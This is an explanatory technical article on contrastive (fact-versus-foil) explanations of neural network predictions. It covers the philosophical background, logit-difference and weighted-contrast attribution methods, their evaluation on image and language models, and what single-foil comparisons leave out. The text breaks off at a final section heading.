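# Contrastive explanations of individual predictions and global understanding of deep neural networks

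## Two questions about a neural network: why this output, and how does it work?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the network does well on a set of examples. Since nobody writes down the resulting rules, people who use or study a network often have to ask afterwards why it did what it did. Many of these questions compare two outputs. For example, someone might ask why a network labelled a photo "husky" rather than "wolf". The output the network gave, "husky", is called the fact, and the alternative, "wolf", is called the foil. A contrastive explanation says why the network produced the fact rather than the foil.

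A different question is how the network works as a whole. A person may know why one photo got the label "husky" without knowing what the network will do with the next photo or how its parts produce labels. Whether many such explanations would amount to an understanding of the whole network depends on what they contain.

### From input to label

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its first layer receives the input as a list of numbers (for a photo, the brightness of each pixel in each colour), computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple step such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. A deep network has many such layers. The list that a layer computes for an input is that layer's representation of the input, and the individual numbers in it are activations.

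The last layer is usually linear, which means that it only takes weighted sums. Write h for the representation that reaches it. Each class k has its own list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, and the class gets the score

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

where the dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products. This raw score is the logit of class k. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

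pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network has three classes, and its logits for a photo are 5 for husky, 4 for wolf and 1 for fox. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. Adding 10 to all three logits changes none of these percentages, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each by the same factor. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. Husky's logit is 1 higher than wolf's, which makes husky e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as wolf. If the fox logit alone rose to 4.5, husky's probability would drop to 51%, but husky would still be 2.7 times as probable as wolf.

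Language models are also classifiers. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the classes are all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, often a hundred thousand or more. The layers build a representation of the text so far, a last linear layer gives every token a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. So "why 'Paris' rather than 'London' at this point?" has the same form as the question about the husky. A question about a whole reply, such as why the model refused rather than helped, is harder to put in this form because a reply is a long series of such choices.

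### Fact and foil

The study of contrastive questions began in philosophy. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton uses the example of a famine in India. A farmer blames the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for failing to stock food reserves. Both causes are real, and the two people need not disagree, because they have different foils in mind. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why there is one in India rather than in other countries.

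Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) had already given such questions a formal structure, building on an unpublished manuscript that Bengt Hannson circulated in 1974. In his account, a why-question has three parts: a topic, which is the thing to explain; a contrast class, which is the set of alternatives, including the topic; and a relevance relation, which determines the kind of reason the questioner wants. The relevance relation matters because two people can ask about the same topic and contrast class but want different kinds of reason. A father who asks why the porch light is on usually wants to know its purpose, such as welcoming guests, but if he is rewiring the house, he wants to know about the switch.

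For van Fraassen, a good answer favours the topic over the rest of the contrast class, and it can do so while making the topic less probable. In his schematic case, ten alternatives each begin with a probability of 0.099, and hundreds of others are near zero. After the answer, the topic has a probability of 0.090 and every other alternative about 0.001. The topic is slightly less probable than before, but now far more probable than any alternative. The fox logit above also lowered husky's probability, but it had no effect on the comparison between husky and wolf.

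Favouring is a loose notion, and van Fraassen declined to give a precise measure of it. Peter Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, worked from a causal model, in which explaining an event means giving its causes. Because every event has many causes, he proposed the difference condition to select among them. As Miller (2021) quotes it in *Contrastive explanation*, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. In other words, it must cite a cause of the fact (P) with no counterpart in the case of the foil (Q).

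The famine example shows why the difference condition needs the word "counterpart". David Lewis had suggested a weaker test, which is to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened. Lipton objects that this test accepts causes that don't explain the contrast. If Egypt had no reserves either, India's lack of reserves would not explain why there was a famine in India rather than in Egypt. It would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a famine in Egypt. The difference condition rules it out because Egypt's lack of reserves is its counterpart.

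Lipton admits that the condition is easy to apply only where there are two actual cases to compare. When someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is only one event, and it is unclear what to compare it with. The question about the husky also involves only one photo, but the network computes a logit for both "wolf" and "husky" when it labels the photo. Both scores therefore have actual causes, and one can look for whatever raised the first without raising the second. Another of Lipton's open problems applies fully to networks. Real cases contain many differences, some with opposite effects, and in a photo with thousands of pixels a method has to weigh them.

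The idea reached AI research mainly through *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller wrote it because he worried that researchers were building explanation systems on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. The review has four main findings. People ask for explanations relative to a foil, though they often leave it unsaid. They expect one or two selected causes, never the complete set. They find causes more satisfying than statistics, and they treat explaining as part of a conversation, fitted to what the listener already believes.

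Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Asked why an image is a spider rather than a beetle, it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. In the example's table of features, spiders and beetles also differ in their number of eyes, in having compound eyes and in their wings, so the answer is selected from several differences as well as contrastive. If the question is why an image is a bee rather than a fly, the number of legs no longer helps, because both have six, so the program cites the bee's stinger instead.

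Miller also complained that most existing systems answered contrastive questions with two complete explanations, one for each side, without working out the difference. *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on logical knowledge bases, gives an example that shows why this complaint still matters. A company hires Alice and turns down Bob, though both are qualified. Alice counts as an AI expert because she publishes on machine learning, while Bob publishes on pure mathematics. Taken alone, "why not Bob?" has several correct answers, one of which is that he does not work in AI. Working in AI could have got Bob the job, but Alice was hired because of her publications, so this answer does not correspond to the reason for hiring her. Only an answer built for the comparison is sure to identify their publications as the difference.

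### Foils and changed inputs

Writers on AI often conflate contrastive explanations with counterfactual inputs, which are changed versions of an input on which the network gives a different output. Miller distinguishes the two ideas by what one has to imagine. A contrastive explanation involves a different outcome, called the foil, while a counterfactual, in the theory of causation, is a situation in which the cause is different or missing.

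Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes a request for a counterfactual input as asking which inputs are close to the actual one, by some measure of distance, but get the other decision. The answer is one or more inputs. Suppose that painting the background of the husky photo white changes the label to "wolf". The repainted photo is a valid counterfactual input, but it doesn't show whether the dog's markings did more than the background to put "husky" ahead in the original photo. With more than two classes, a small change may instead turn "husky" into "fox", which doesn't help someone who asked about wolves. One can also explain the contrast without changing any pixels, by comparing what each part of the photo adds to the "husky" and "wolf" logits.

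Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are still closely related. The differences between a photo and the most similar version classified as "wolf" are useful for building a contrastive explanation. Most of the confusion comes from the terminology. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why this and not that?* that in logic-based work, "contrastive explanation", "counterfactual explanation" and "necessary reason" all mean the same thing, a minimal set of features whose change alters the classification. Miller (2021) judged that most AI methods for answering "why not?" questions were counterfactual in this sense and did not explicitly use the difference between fact and foil.

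### Two levels of global understanding

"Understanding the whole network" is ambiguous too. Räz distinguishes the predictor function F, which assigns an output to every input, from the model M that computes it. Function-level understanding means knowing which outputs F assigns across all its inputs. Mechanism-level understanding means knowing how the layers of M compute those outputs.

Understanding a network at one level does not guarantee understanding it at the other. Two pupils may give the same answer to every multiplication problem, one from a memorised table and the other by repeated addition, and a record of their answers will not show which pupil uses which method. Two networks can likewise produce the same outputs through different internal computations. Conversely, an engineer who has every parameter of a network can compute its output for any photo, but may be unable to say how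 the network treats huskies in snow. Räz similarly argues that reciting the entire model and its training history does not explain a single output, because they are too large for anyone to grasp.

Function-level understanding cannot be a list either. The number of possible colour photos of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 brightness levels for each of three colours, has more than 362,000 digits. A person's knowledge of F has to be a shorter description, such as a rule or a tendency, which can be wrong for some inputs.

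An explanation of a single output can cite a feature of the input, as in "because of the pale eyes", or a step in the computation, as in "because activations that track pale eyes feed the husky logit". These two explanations have the same fact and the same foil, but they differ in what van Fraassen calls the relevance relation.

### Contrastive does not mean local

An explanation is local if it concerns the output for one input. The best-known contrastive explanations of networks are local, and it is easy to take the two words for one property. They can come apart in both directions:

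| | Contrastive | Not contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Why "husky" rather than "wolf" for this photo? | Why did the network label this photo "husky"? |
| **General** | Why do trained networks generalise rather than overfit? | What function does this network compute, and by what steps? |

The right-hand column rests on the assumption that a request for explanation does not need a foil. Räz defends this assumption against Miller. His example of a local case is a person who asks why they got a certain prediction, with no alternative in mind. This question is very broad, but if the model is a simple formula with a few variables, writing down the formula answers it in full.

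The question about generalising also comes from Räz. A network generalises if it does well on examples it was not trained on, and it overfits if it matches its training examples closely but fails on new ones. Many deep networks have so many parameters relative to the number of training examples that one would expect them to overfit, but in practice they mostly do not. In 2024 Räz found several promising proposals for why this is so, but no satisfactory answer. The question contrasts two possible outcomes of training and does not concern any single photo.

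A contrastive question can also be about all the inputs of one classifier. Geibinger and colleagues define a "global contrastive explanation" as one that states what separates everything in one class from everything in another. In their small example, there are three statements, each true or false. The first class contains the cases with exactly two true statements, and the second contains those with exactly one. The explanation says that at least two statements are true in the first class and at least two are false in the second. It also gives what the classes share, which is that at least one statement is true and at least one is false. This covers all the cases without mentioning any particular one. However, the method works on logical formulas, and a deep network does not come with a short formula for a class such as "husky".

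An answer to "why husky rather than wolf for this photo?" covers only one photo and one comparison. Explaining a thousand more photos against the same foil, wolf, would still leave out comparisons with other classes.

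## Explaining the difference between two class scores

A direct way to answer "why husky rather than wolf?" for a photo is to subtract the wolf logit from the husky logit and divide the difference among the parts of the photo. Any such division of a score is called an attribution. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map, in which the colour of each pixel or word shows its share of the score. Many heat maps divide up the logit of only one class, which makes them a poor guide to the difference between two classes' scores.

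### A classifier with three features

Suppose the last layer of a small classifier receives only three activations, which track an animal, a collar and snow. The table gives their values for one photo, along with the weights and logits of three classes.

| | Animal | Collar | Snow | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Activation** | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| **Husky weights** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| **Wolf weights** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
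| **Car weights** | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Each activation times its weight is that feature's contribution to the logit. The husky logit consists of 6 from the animal feature, 2 from the collar and nothing from the snow, so an attribution of this logit alone gives three quarters of the credit to "animal". The arithmetic is right, but the wolf logit also gets 6 from the same feature. Subtraction removes it:

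husky − wolf = (3 − 3) × 2 + (2 − 0) × 1 + (0 − 2) × 0.5 = 0 + 2 − 1 = 1

The collar puts husky ahead of wolf, the snow favors wolf, and the animal feature contributes equally to both scores. If the foil is car instead, the differences for the same photo are 8 for animal, 2 for collar and 0 for snow, so the animal feature becomes the main reason husky scores higher.

Now suppose an engineer adds five times the animal activation to every logit. For this photo that is 10 points each, so the logits become 18, 17 and 8, and 16 of the husky logit's 18 points come from the animal feature. The probabilities stay at 73%, 27% and about 0.003%, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The features' contributions to the husky logit minus the wolf logit are also still 0, 2 and −1. If the engineer instead subtracts three times the animal activation from every logit,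 the animal feature contributes nothing to the husky logit. All three versions give the same probabilities for every possible photo, so no test of their outputs could show whether the animal feature's contribution to the husky logit should be 6, 16 or 0.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, stated the general result. It concerns gradients, which many attribution methods use. The gradient of a score, written ∇, lists how fast the score rises as each number in the input increases slightly. Take any function g of the input x and add it to every logit:

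z̃ₖ(x) = zₖ(x) + g(x), so ∇z̃ₖ(x) = ∇zₖ(x) + ∇g(x)

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Because g is arbitrary, the gradient of a single logit can take any form without changing what the classifier does. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless. The difference between two logits doesn't depend on g, because g cancels in the subtraction.

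Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed the effect on a real image network, VGG19. They used Grad-CAM, a popular method for networks whose layers have many channels, each a coarse spatial grid of activations. To make a heat map, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of a class score over each channel, then sums the channels weighted by these averages. Lerma and Lucas summed the top left activations of all channels in the last of these layers, multiplied the sum by ten and added it to every logit. On one photo, the heat map for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the top left corner, and the map for "maze" moved to the same corner. Maps computed from the probabilities did not move. Further training would not undo the change, because the loss does not depend on the added amount.

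Nobody has tampered with most networks, and their single-logit maps often do highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect this is because a logit also roughly measures how typical the image is of its class. The gradient maps became clearer when they trained networks to make the logit a better measure of typicality, and deteriorated when they made it a worse one. If they are right, a single-logit map for "husky" mostly shows what the network treats as typical of huskies, much of which may also be typical of wolves.

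### Dividing up the difference in a deep network

The contributions in the example are exact because the last layer only takes weighted sums. Pixels and words reach the logits through many nonlinear steps, so a method that attributes the difference to them has to approximate. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three standard methods to contrasts. Write xᵢ for one part of the input, t for the fact and f for the foil. Contrastive gradient × input is

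Sᵢ = ∇ᵢ(zₜ(x) − z_f(x)) · xᵢ

where ∇ᵢ is the part of the gradient that belongs to xᵢ. To compute it, a program runs the network, subtracts the two logits, works backwards through the layers to get the gradient of the difference, and multiplies this gradient by the input. Contrastive erasure compares the full input with a version in which zeros replace part i:

Sᵢ = [zₜ(x) − zₜ(x without i)] − [z_f(x) − z_f(x without i)]

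The first bracket is how much the fact's score drops when part i is removed, and the second is how much the foil's score drops. Both formulas give 0, 2 and −1 for the three features above. The third method, the gradient norm, sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so it can't show whether a word favours the fact or the foil.

In a deep network the two formulas can disagree. Erasure measures a real change in the output, but it takes an extra run for each part of the input. The gradient needs only one backward pass, but it describes the effect of tiny changes, and removing a word is a larger change. Both can miss duplicate evidence. Suppose the dog wears a collar and a name tag, each with an activation of 1, and the husky logit receives 2 × min(1, collar + tag). Erasing either one leaves the logit unchanged, and the gradient is zero, but erasing both lowers the logit by 2. The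 scores of the parts therefore need not add up to the logit difference.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) aims to keep the total constant. It starts from a logit and passes it back one layer at a time. In a common version, a unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺) Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the next layer and w⁺ means that only positive weights count. Each unit thus divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied.

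Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested whether LRP maps depend on the class being explained. For photos containing both zebras and elephants, the VGG16 network's maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were practically the same, and each showed both animals. For other photos, even a map for ten randomly chosen classes looked almost identical to the map for the top prediction. They argue that the maps are similar because relevance can flow back only through units that were active for the photo, and these units are the same whichever class the calculation starts from.

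To fix this, Gu and colleagues built an artificial opposite class, "non-zebra", by spreading the zebra score evenly over all the other classes. They ran LRP from this class as well, subtracted the resulting map from the zebra map and set negative values to zero. With this contrastive version (CLRP), the zebra and elephant maps each showed only their own animal, even where the herds mixed. In the husky example, however, setting negative values to zero would hide the fact that the snow counted for wolf.

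The measured gains were less dramatic than the pictures. Gu and colleagues covered a patch of 9 by 9 pixels at the peak of each map and measured the drop in the correct class's score, averaged over the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. On the older network AlexNet, the average drop was 0.162 with LRP and 0.209 with CLRP. On VGG16, it was only slightly larger with CLRP (0.384) than with LRP (0.371), while guided backpropagation, which uses no contrast, reached 0.448. A method can do well on this test by finding a pixel that matters to the correct class, even though that pixel may also matter to other classes. Gu and colleagues also report that similar classes still got similar maps, which is a serious limitation because people are most likely to ask about similar classes.

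### Which foil?

If someone asks only "why husky?", without naming a foil such as wolf, the method has to choose one. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) show how much this choice can matter. They compute the loss the network would have if the foil were the correct label, and feed the gradient of that loss to Grad-CAM. This gradient is Σₛ pₛ∇zₛ − ∇z_f, where s runs over all the classes and f is the foil. If the network gives the fact nearly all the probability, this is almost the gradient of the logit difference between fact and foil.

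For a photo of a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the bird's body, and the contrast with "flamingo" highlighted its neck. For a photo of a bull mastiff, most of the 999 possible foils in ImageNet gave the same map. Contrasts with golf balls and minibuses, for example, both highlighted the dog's face, because neither object has one. Only a similar class, such as "boxer", led to something more specific, in this case the snout.

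Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare three ways of choosing the foil automatically. Let φₖ be the attribution of class k's logit. Mean contrast subtracts the average φ of all the other classes. Max contrast subtracts only the φ of the class with the highest logit among them. Wang and Wang's own proposal, weighted contrast, subtracts a weighted average:

φₜ − Σₛ≠ₜ αₛφₛ, with αₛ = exp(zₛ) / Σₖ≠ₜ exp(zₖ)

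The weights α are the probabilities that softmax would give the other classes if the fact were not among the options. For the example photo, the methods give:

| Attribution for husky | Animal | Collar | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Husky logit alone** | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| **Mean contrast** | 4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| **Max contrast (wolf)** | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| **Weighted contrast** | 0.001 | 2 | −1.000 |

Mean contrast gives the car as much weight as the wolf, although the network gave the car almost no probability. The problem grows with the number of classes. On a set of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that mean contrast looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM, because the maps of the other 199 classes largely cancelled out. Max contrast ignores all but one of the other classes, so the maps for the two most probable classes are exact opposites, and a third candidate has no influence on either.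 In one photo, the bird's head supported both the top class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird. Weighted contrast showed that the head favoured the cowbird, but max contrast did not show this.

Weighted contrast also has a simple relation to the probability of the fact. If the fact's logit rises slightly, its probability pₜ rises at the rate pₜ(1 − pₜ). If another class's logit rises, pₜ falls at the rate pₜpₛ. Adding up these effects gives

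∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ)∇zₜ − Σₛ≠ₜ pₜpₛ∇zₛ

Dividing pₛ by 1 − pₜ gives exactly αₛ, so the right-hand side equals

pₜ(1 − pₜ) × [∇zₜ − Σₛ≠ₜ αₛ∇zₛ]

The brackets contain the weighted contrast of the gradients. The factor in front is a positive number, about 0.2 for the husky photo, that is the same for every feature. Attributing the probability therefore produces the same heat map as weighted contrast, on a different scale. The argument also applies to gradient × input, and to Grad-CAM if it skips its usual last step of removing negative values. It doesn't apply to erasure, which compares whole runs of the network. A programmer can get weighted contrast by starting the backward pass after softmax instead of before it.

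Weighted contrast is convenient, but the network's own probabilities determine the foil. If a radiologist asks why a network chose one diagnosis over another that it considered very unlikely, weighted contrast will mostly compare the chosen diagnosis with some third one. A plain difference between the logits of the two diagnoses answers the radiologist's question.

### Testing weighted contrast

Wang and Wang tested the maps by blurring. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test with their own code, on a version of VGG16 that they had trained to recognise the 200 bird species. They selected photos in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they blurred everything except the areas that the map marked as positive for that class, or everything except the negative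 areas. They then measured how the probability of the top two classes was split between them. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

| | Unblurred photo | Positive areas kept: original | Positive areas kept: weighted | Negative areas kept: original | Negative areas kept: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top class** | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| **Second class** | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

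Keeping the areas of a photo that support the second class and blurring the rest should raise that class's share. The share rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the original map, still below the first class's share, and to 0.759 with the weighted map. Keeping only the areas that the original map marked as evidence against the second class should have lowered its share, but the share rose to 0.402. Blurring much of a photo probably pulls the two classes towards equal shares whichever areas remain, which could explain a good part of the rise to 0.461 but not the rise to 0.759.

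The figures are close to those of Wang and Wang, who reported a rise from 0.290 to 0.406 with the original map and to 0.776 with the weighted one. The heat maps looked different, however, with much larger negative areas. Eriksson and colleagues also had to correct an equation and a step size before they could repeat another experiment.

Their main objection is that these tests all measure success by class probability. Weighted contrast attributes that probability, so it was always likely to beat a map of the logit. But Srinivas and Fleuret had recommended scoring such tests by probability or accuracy, because a change in one logit may be uninformative about the decision. Probability is a reasonable measure for explaining why a model chose husky over wolf, though the weighted map's better score then mostly confirms what the algebra already implies. In the experiment that needed correcting,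 each map guided tiny changes to the pixels. The original and mean maps raised the logit, while the weighted and max maps raised the probability and accuracy, as expected from what each attributes.

The advantage also depends on the top two classes having similar probabilities. In photos where the second class had a probability below 0.1, the top class had an average share of 0.985. Keeping the areas marked positive for the top class gave an average share of 0.981 with the original map and 0.979 with the weighted one. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the maps of many improbable classes cancel out in the weighted average, so subtracting it changes little.

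### Explaining several candidates at once

A photo can contain several objects, each with its own set of rival labels. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, give the example of a photo with a cello on the right and a guitar on the left. The network ResNet50 gave it the labels cello (0.839), acoustic guitar (0.081), banjo (0.036), violin (0.021) and electric guitar (0.008). The runner-up, acoustic guitar, refers to the other instrument. Contrasting cello with acoustic guitar therefore shows where the cello is in the photo, and only the contrast with violin shows what made the network label that instrument a cello.

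Their method, contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX), first sorts the labels into groups that the network tends to confuse with each other. To do this, it runs the network on the training images, records the top labels for each image, and groups labels that often appear together. It then makes heat maps in two stages. The first stage contrasts each group with the other groups, which separates the two instruments. The second contrasts each label with the rest of its own group. The second-stage map for "cello" highlighted the bottom of the instrument's body, and the one for "violin" highlighted the middle of the strings.

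CWOX treats a group of classes C as a single class whose logit is log Σ exp(zₛ), summed over the group's members. The gradient of this logit is the average of the members' gradients, weighted by their softmax probabilities within the group. When the map of the logits is gradient-based, the second stage is therefore also weighted contrast, but only among labels that compete for the same object. Like CLRP, CWOX drops the negative values.

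Xie and colleagues deleted pixels in the order given by each map and tracked the probability of the class multiplied by one minus the probability of its rivals. A low average means the map put the deciding pixels early in the order. Over 10,000 ImageNet photos with ResNet50 and Grad-CAM, the average was 0.0075 for separate maps of each class, 0.0072 for maps contrasting each label with all the other top labels, and 0.0058 for the two-stage method. So most of the gain came from picking suitable rivals, and little from subtraction alone. This score also consists of probabilities, so part of the objection to the blurring test applies here.

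The researchers also gave students two heat maps and two confusable labels and asked which map belonged to which label. Students with experience of training image networks got 83% of the matches right with CWOX and 45% with separate maps, where guessing would give about 50%. First-year students got 75% and 40%. A correct match shows that the two maps are recognisably different, but not that the student could predict the label of a new photo.

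### Grammar as a test for language models

Language models have a much larger set of possible foils, and an attribution for a single token often doesn't show why the model predicted that token rather than another. Yin and Neubig use the text "Can you stop the dog from", which the 2019 model GPT-2 continued with "barking". Gradient × input for "barking" alone gave most credit to "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" came next, but "crying" and "walking" fit just as well. With "crying" as the foil, the credit went to "dog", and with "walking" it went to "stop".

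Grammar can be used to check such maps because it determines which word should settle the choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Yin and Neubig took twelve kinds of such sentence pairs from BLiMP, a test set of English grammar, and wrote rules to find the deciding word in each. They ran the test on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model from 2021. One of their measures scores each pair 1 if the map ranks the deciding word first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on, then averages the scores. The table shows three of the results for GPT-2 with gradient × input.

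| Choice | Average distance of the deciding word | Random ranking | Fact alone | Fact minus foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"teenagers ... themselves" / "herself"** | 2.9 words | 0.741 | 0.497 | 0.860 |
| **"A sketch of lights doesn't" / "don't"** | 3.9 words | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 |
| **"that grocery store" / "stores"** and similar | 1 word | 0.449 | 0.983 | 0.603 |

When the deciding word was some distance away, the single-token map did worse than a random ranking and the contrastive map did clearly better. When the deciding word came just before the predicted word, the single-token map did better than the contrastive one. A method that tends to score the last word highly will do very well in such cases, regardless of how the model made its prediction. Contrastive erasure on GPT-Neo was one exception to the reversal, improving the score for the same kind of sentence from 0.543 to 0.811.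 For most methods, the gain from adding a foil grew with the distance to the deciding word.

The test assumes that the model relies on the word that determines the grammatically correct choice. If GPT-2 picked "themselves" because of some other cue, an accurate map would show that cue and get a low score. High scores therefore show that the maps match a linguist's analysis, which is good evidence about the model only to the extent that the model solves the problem as a linguist would. Yin and Neubig also grouped foils by their maps and had people use the maps to predict GPT-2's choices.

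*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also starts from a model's preference for the grammatical sentence in a pair, but attributes it to training examples instead of words in the input. It uses influence functions to estimate how the preference would change if a given example carried less weight in training.

### Contrasts in current language models

Work since 2025 has moved to newer models and longer inputs. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) contrasts activations rather than logits in text classifiers, and on the language model Llama-2 it outperformed competing attribution methods at ranking words by relevance. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied logit differences to real mistakes that small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) made on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and long tasks with tools. For each mistake, they looked for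 the first wrong token and a better alternative, then attributed the difference between the two logits using a version of LRP for language models.

In one case, the user wanted a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without any commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The heat map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, although it did in the 4-billion-parameter model. Failures in which a relevant word had too little weight were the most common in all four tests. Masking about two of the highest-ranked tokens was typically enough to turn the model away from the wrong token, so the maps found words that affected the output.

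However, most failures had no suitable foil. Tan and colleagues required that inserting the alternative token lead the model back to a correct answer, and that the logits differ by more than 1. Only 17% of the failures on long tasks met these conditions, 20% in coding, 21% in instruction following and 41% in mathematics. Heat maps of the input explained the majority of these selected cases in every area except mathematics, so they explained a small minority of all the failures. In one mathematical case, the model wrote that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4 and then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The mistake lies in the calculation, so no word in the prompt accounts for it.

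Long replies add a further difficulty, because part of the credit for a token can go to words that the model itself wrote earlier. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against reading such a map as if it covered only the prompt, and calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary might take the map as a record of how the source document led to the statement, when much of the influence came from the model's own previous sentence. Explaining the document's influence on the whole summary requires a different score, the sum of the log probabilities of all the summary's tokens.

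## What the comparison leaves out: features that both classes share

In the three-feature classifier, the animal feature gave 6 points to husky and 6 to wolf, so it canceled out in the comparison. The last layer of a real network may receive a thousand activations or more, and we can use simple geometry to calculate how much of this input a comparison between two classes leaves out.

### One direction for each pair

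Think of the representation h as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each activation. The weights of each class form an arrow in the same space. Write w₁ for the fact's weights and w₂ for the foil's. Apart from a constant that is the same for every input, the logit difference is

z₁ − z₂ = w₁ · h − w₂ · h = u · h, where u = w₁ − w₂

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, call u the contrastive direction. Now take any direction v that is orthogonal to u, meaning at right angles to it, so that v · u = 0. Then

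v · (w₁ − w₂) = 0, so v · w₁ = v · w₂

Moving the representation along v therefore changes both logits by the same amount. The part of h orthogonal to u contributes equally to the logits of the fact and the foil, so only the part along u can contribute more to one than to the other.

To isolate that part, write h as a multiple of u plus a remainder r that is orthogonal to u: h = cu + r. Taking the dot product of both sides with u gives u · h = c(u · u), because r · u is zero. Solving for c and dropping r gives the projection of h onto u:

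C(h) = [(u · h) / (u · u)] u

The husky weights are (3, 2, 0) and the wolf weights are (3, 0, 2), so u is (0, 2, −2). The photo's representation h is (2, 1, 0.5), so u · h is 1 and u · u is 8. The projection is therefore (0, 0.25, −0.25), which has no animal activation. It lowers the husky logit from 8 to 0.5 and the wolf logit from 7 to −0.5. Both fall by 7.5, so only their difference stays the same. Jacovi and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they write that one can discard the orthogonal directions without influencing the two logits.

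The projection also doesn't show which features produced the difference. The collar contributed 2 and the snow −1, but in the projected version each contributes 0.5, because the projection preserves only the total. To test a feature, Jacovi and colleagues remove it and see how the comparison changes. They take the fact's share of the probability that fact and foil have between them, and subtract the share after the removal from the share before it:

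δ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) − q₁/(q₁ + q₂)

where p stands for the probabilities before the removal and q for those after it. Removing the collar lowers husky's share from 0.73 to 0.27, so δ is 0.46. Removing the animal feature gives 0. The share depends only on the logit difference, so δ comes out the same with or without the projection.

### What a single foil hides

The projection does make a difference once other classes come in. These are the probabilities for the husky photo if the last layer receives the full representation, or only its projection onto one contrastive direction:

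| | Husky | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full representation** | 73% | 27% | 0.003% |
| **Husky–wolf direction only** | 51% | 19% | 31% |
| **Husky–car direction only** | 88% | 12% | 0.004% |

In the second row, the car's probability jumps to 31% because the husky–wolf direction doesn't include the animal feature, which was the main reason the car had been ruled out. With car as the foil, u is (4, 2, 0), so the animal feature has the largest weight and the probabilities stay fairly close to the original ones.

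Jacovi and colleagues found the same pattern in RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained to read short biographies and pick one of 27 professions. They kept only one contrastive direction and measured the change in the whole set of probabilities with a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. For people the model labelled attorneys, the divergence was 0.528 with "DJ" as the foil and 2.195 with "paralegal". For those it labelled physicians, it was 0.847 with "paralegal" and 3.867 with "surgeon". Comparisons with a more similar foil tend to leave out more of the evidence for the fact.

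One biography describes a "top medicine student", whom the model labelled a physician although the correct label was surgeon. When the researchers masked words and pairs of words in turn, "top medicine" had the largest effect on the overall prediction, but "patients died" had the largest effect on the choice between physician and surgeon. Surgeons study medicine too, so the phrase that led the model to place this person in medicine is missing from the explanation of why it chose physician over surgeon.

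Comparisons with all the foils together leave out nothing that affects the probabilities. Write dₛ for the fact's logit minus the logit of class s. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the fact's logit gives

pₜ = 1 / (1 + Σₛ≠ₜ exp(−dₛ)) and pₛ = pₜ exp(−dₛ)

For the husky photo, the first formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻¹⁰), or 73%. Someone who knows every dₛ can therefore calculate every probability for this input.

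### Counting the directions

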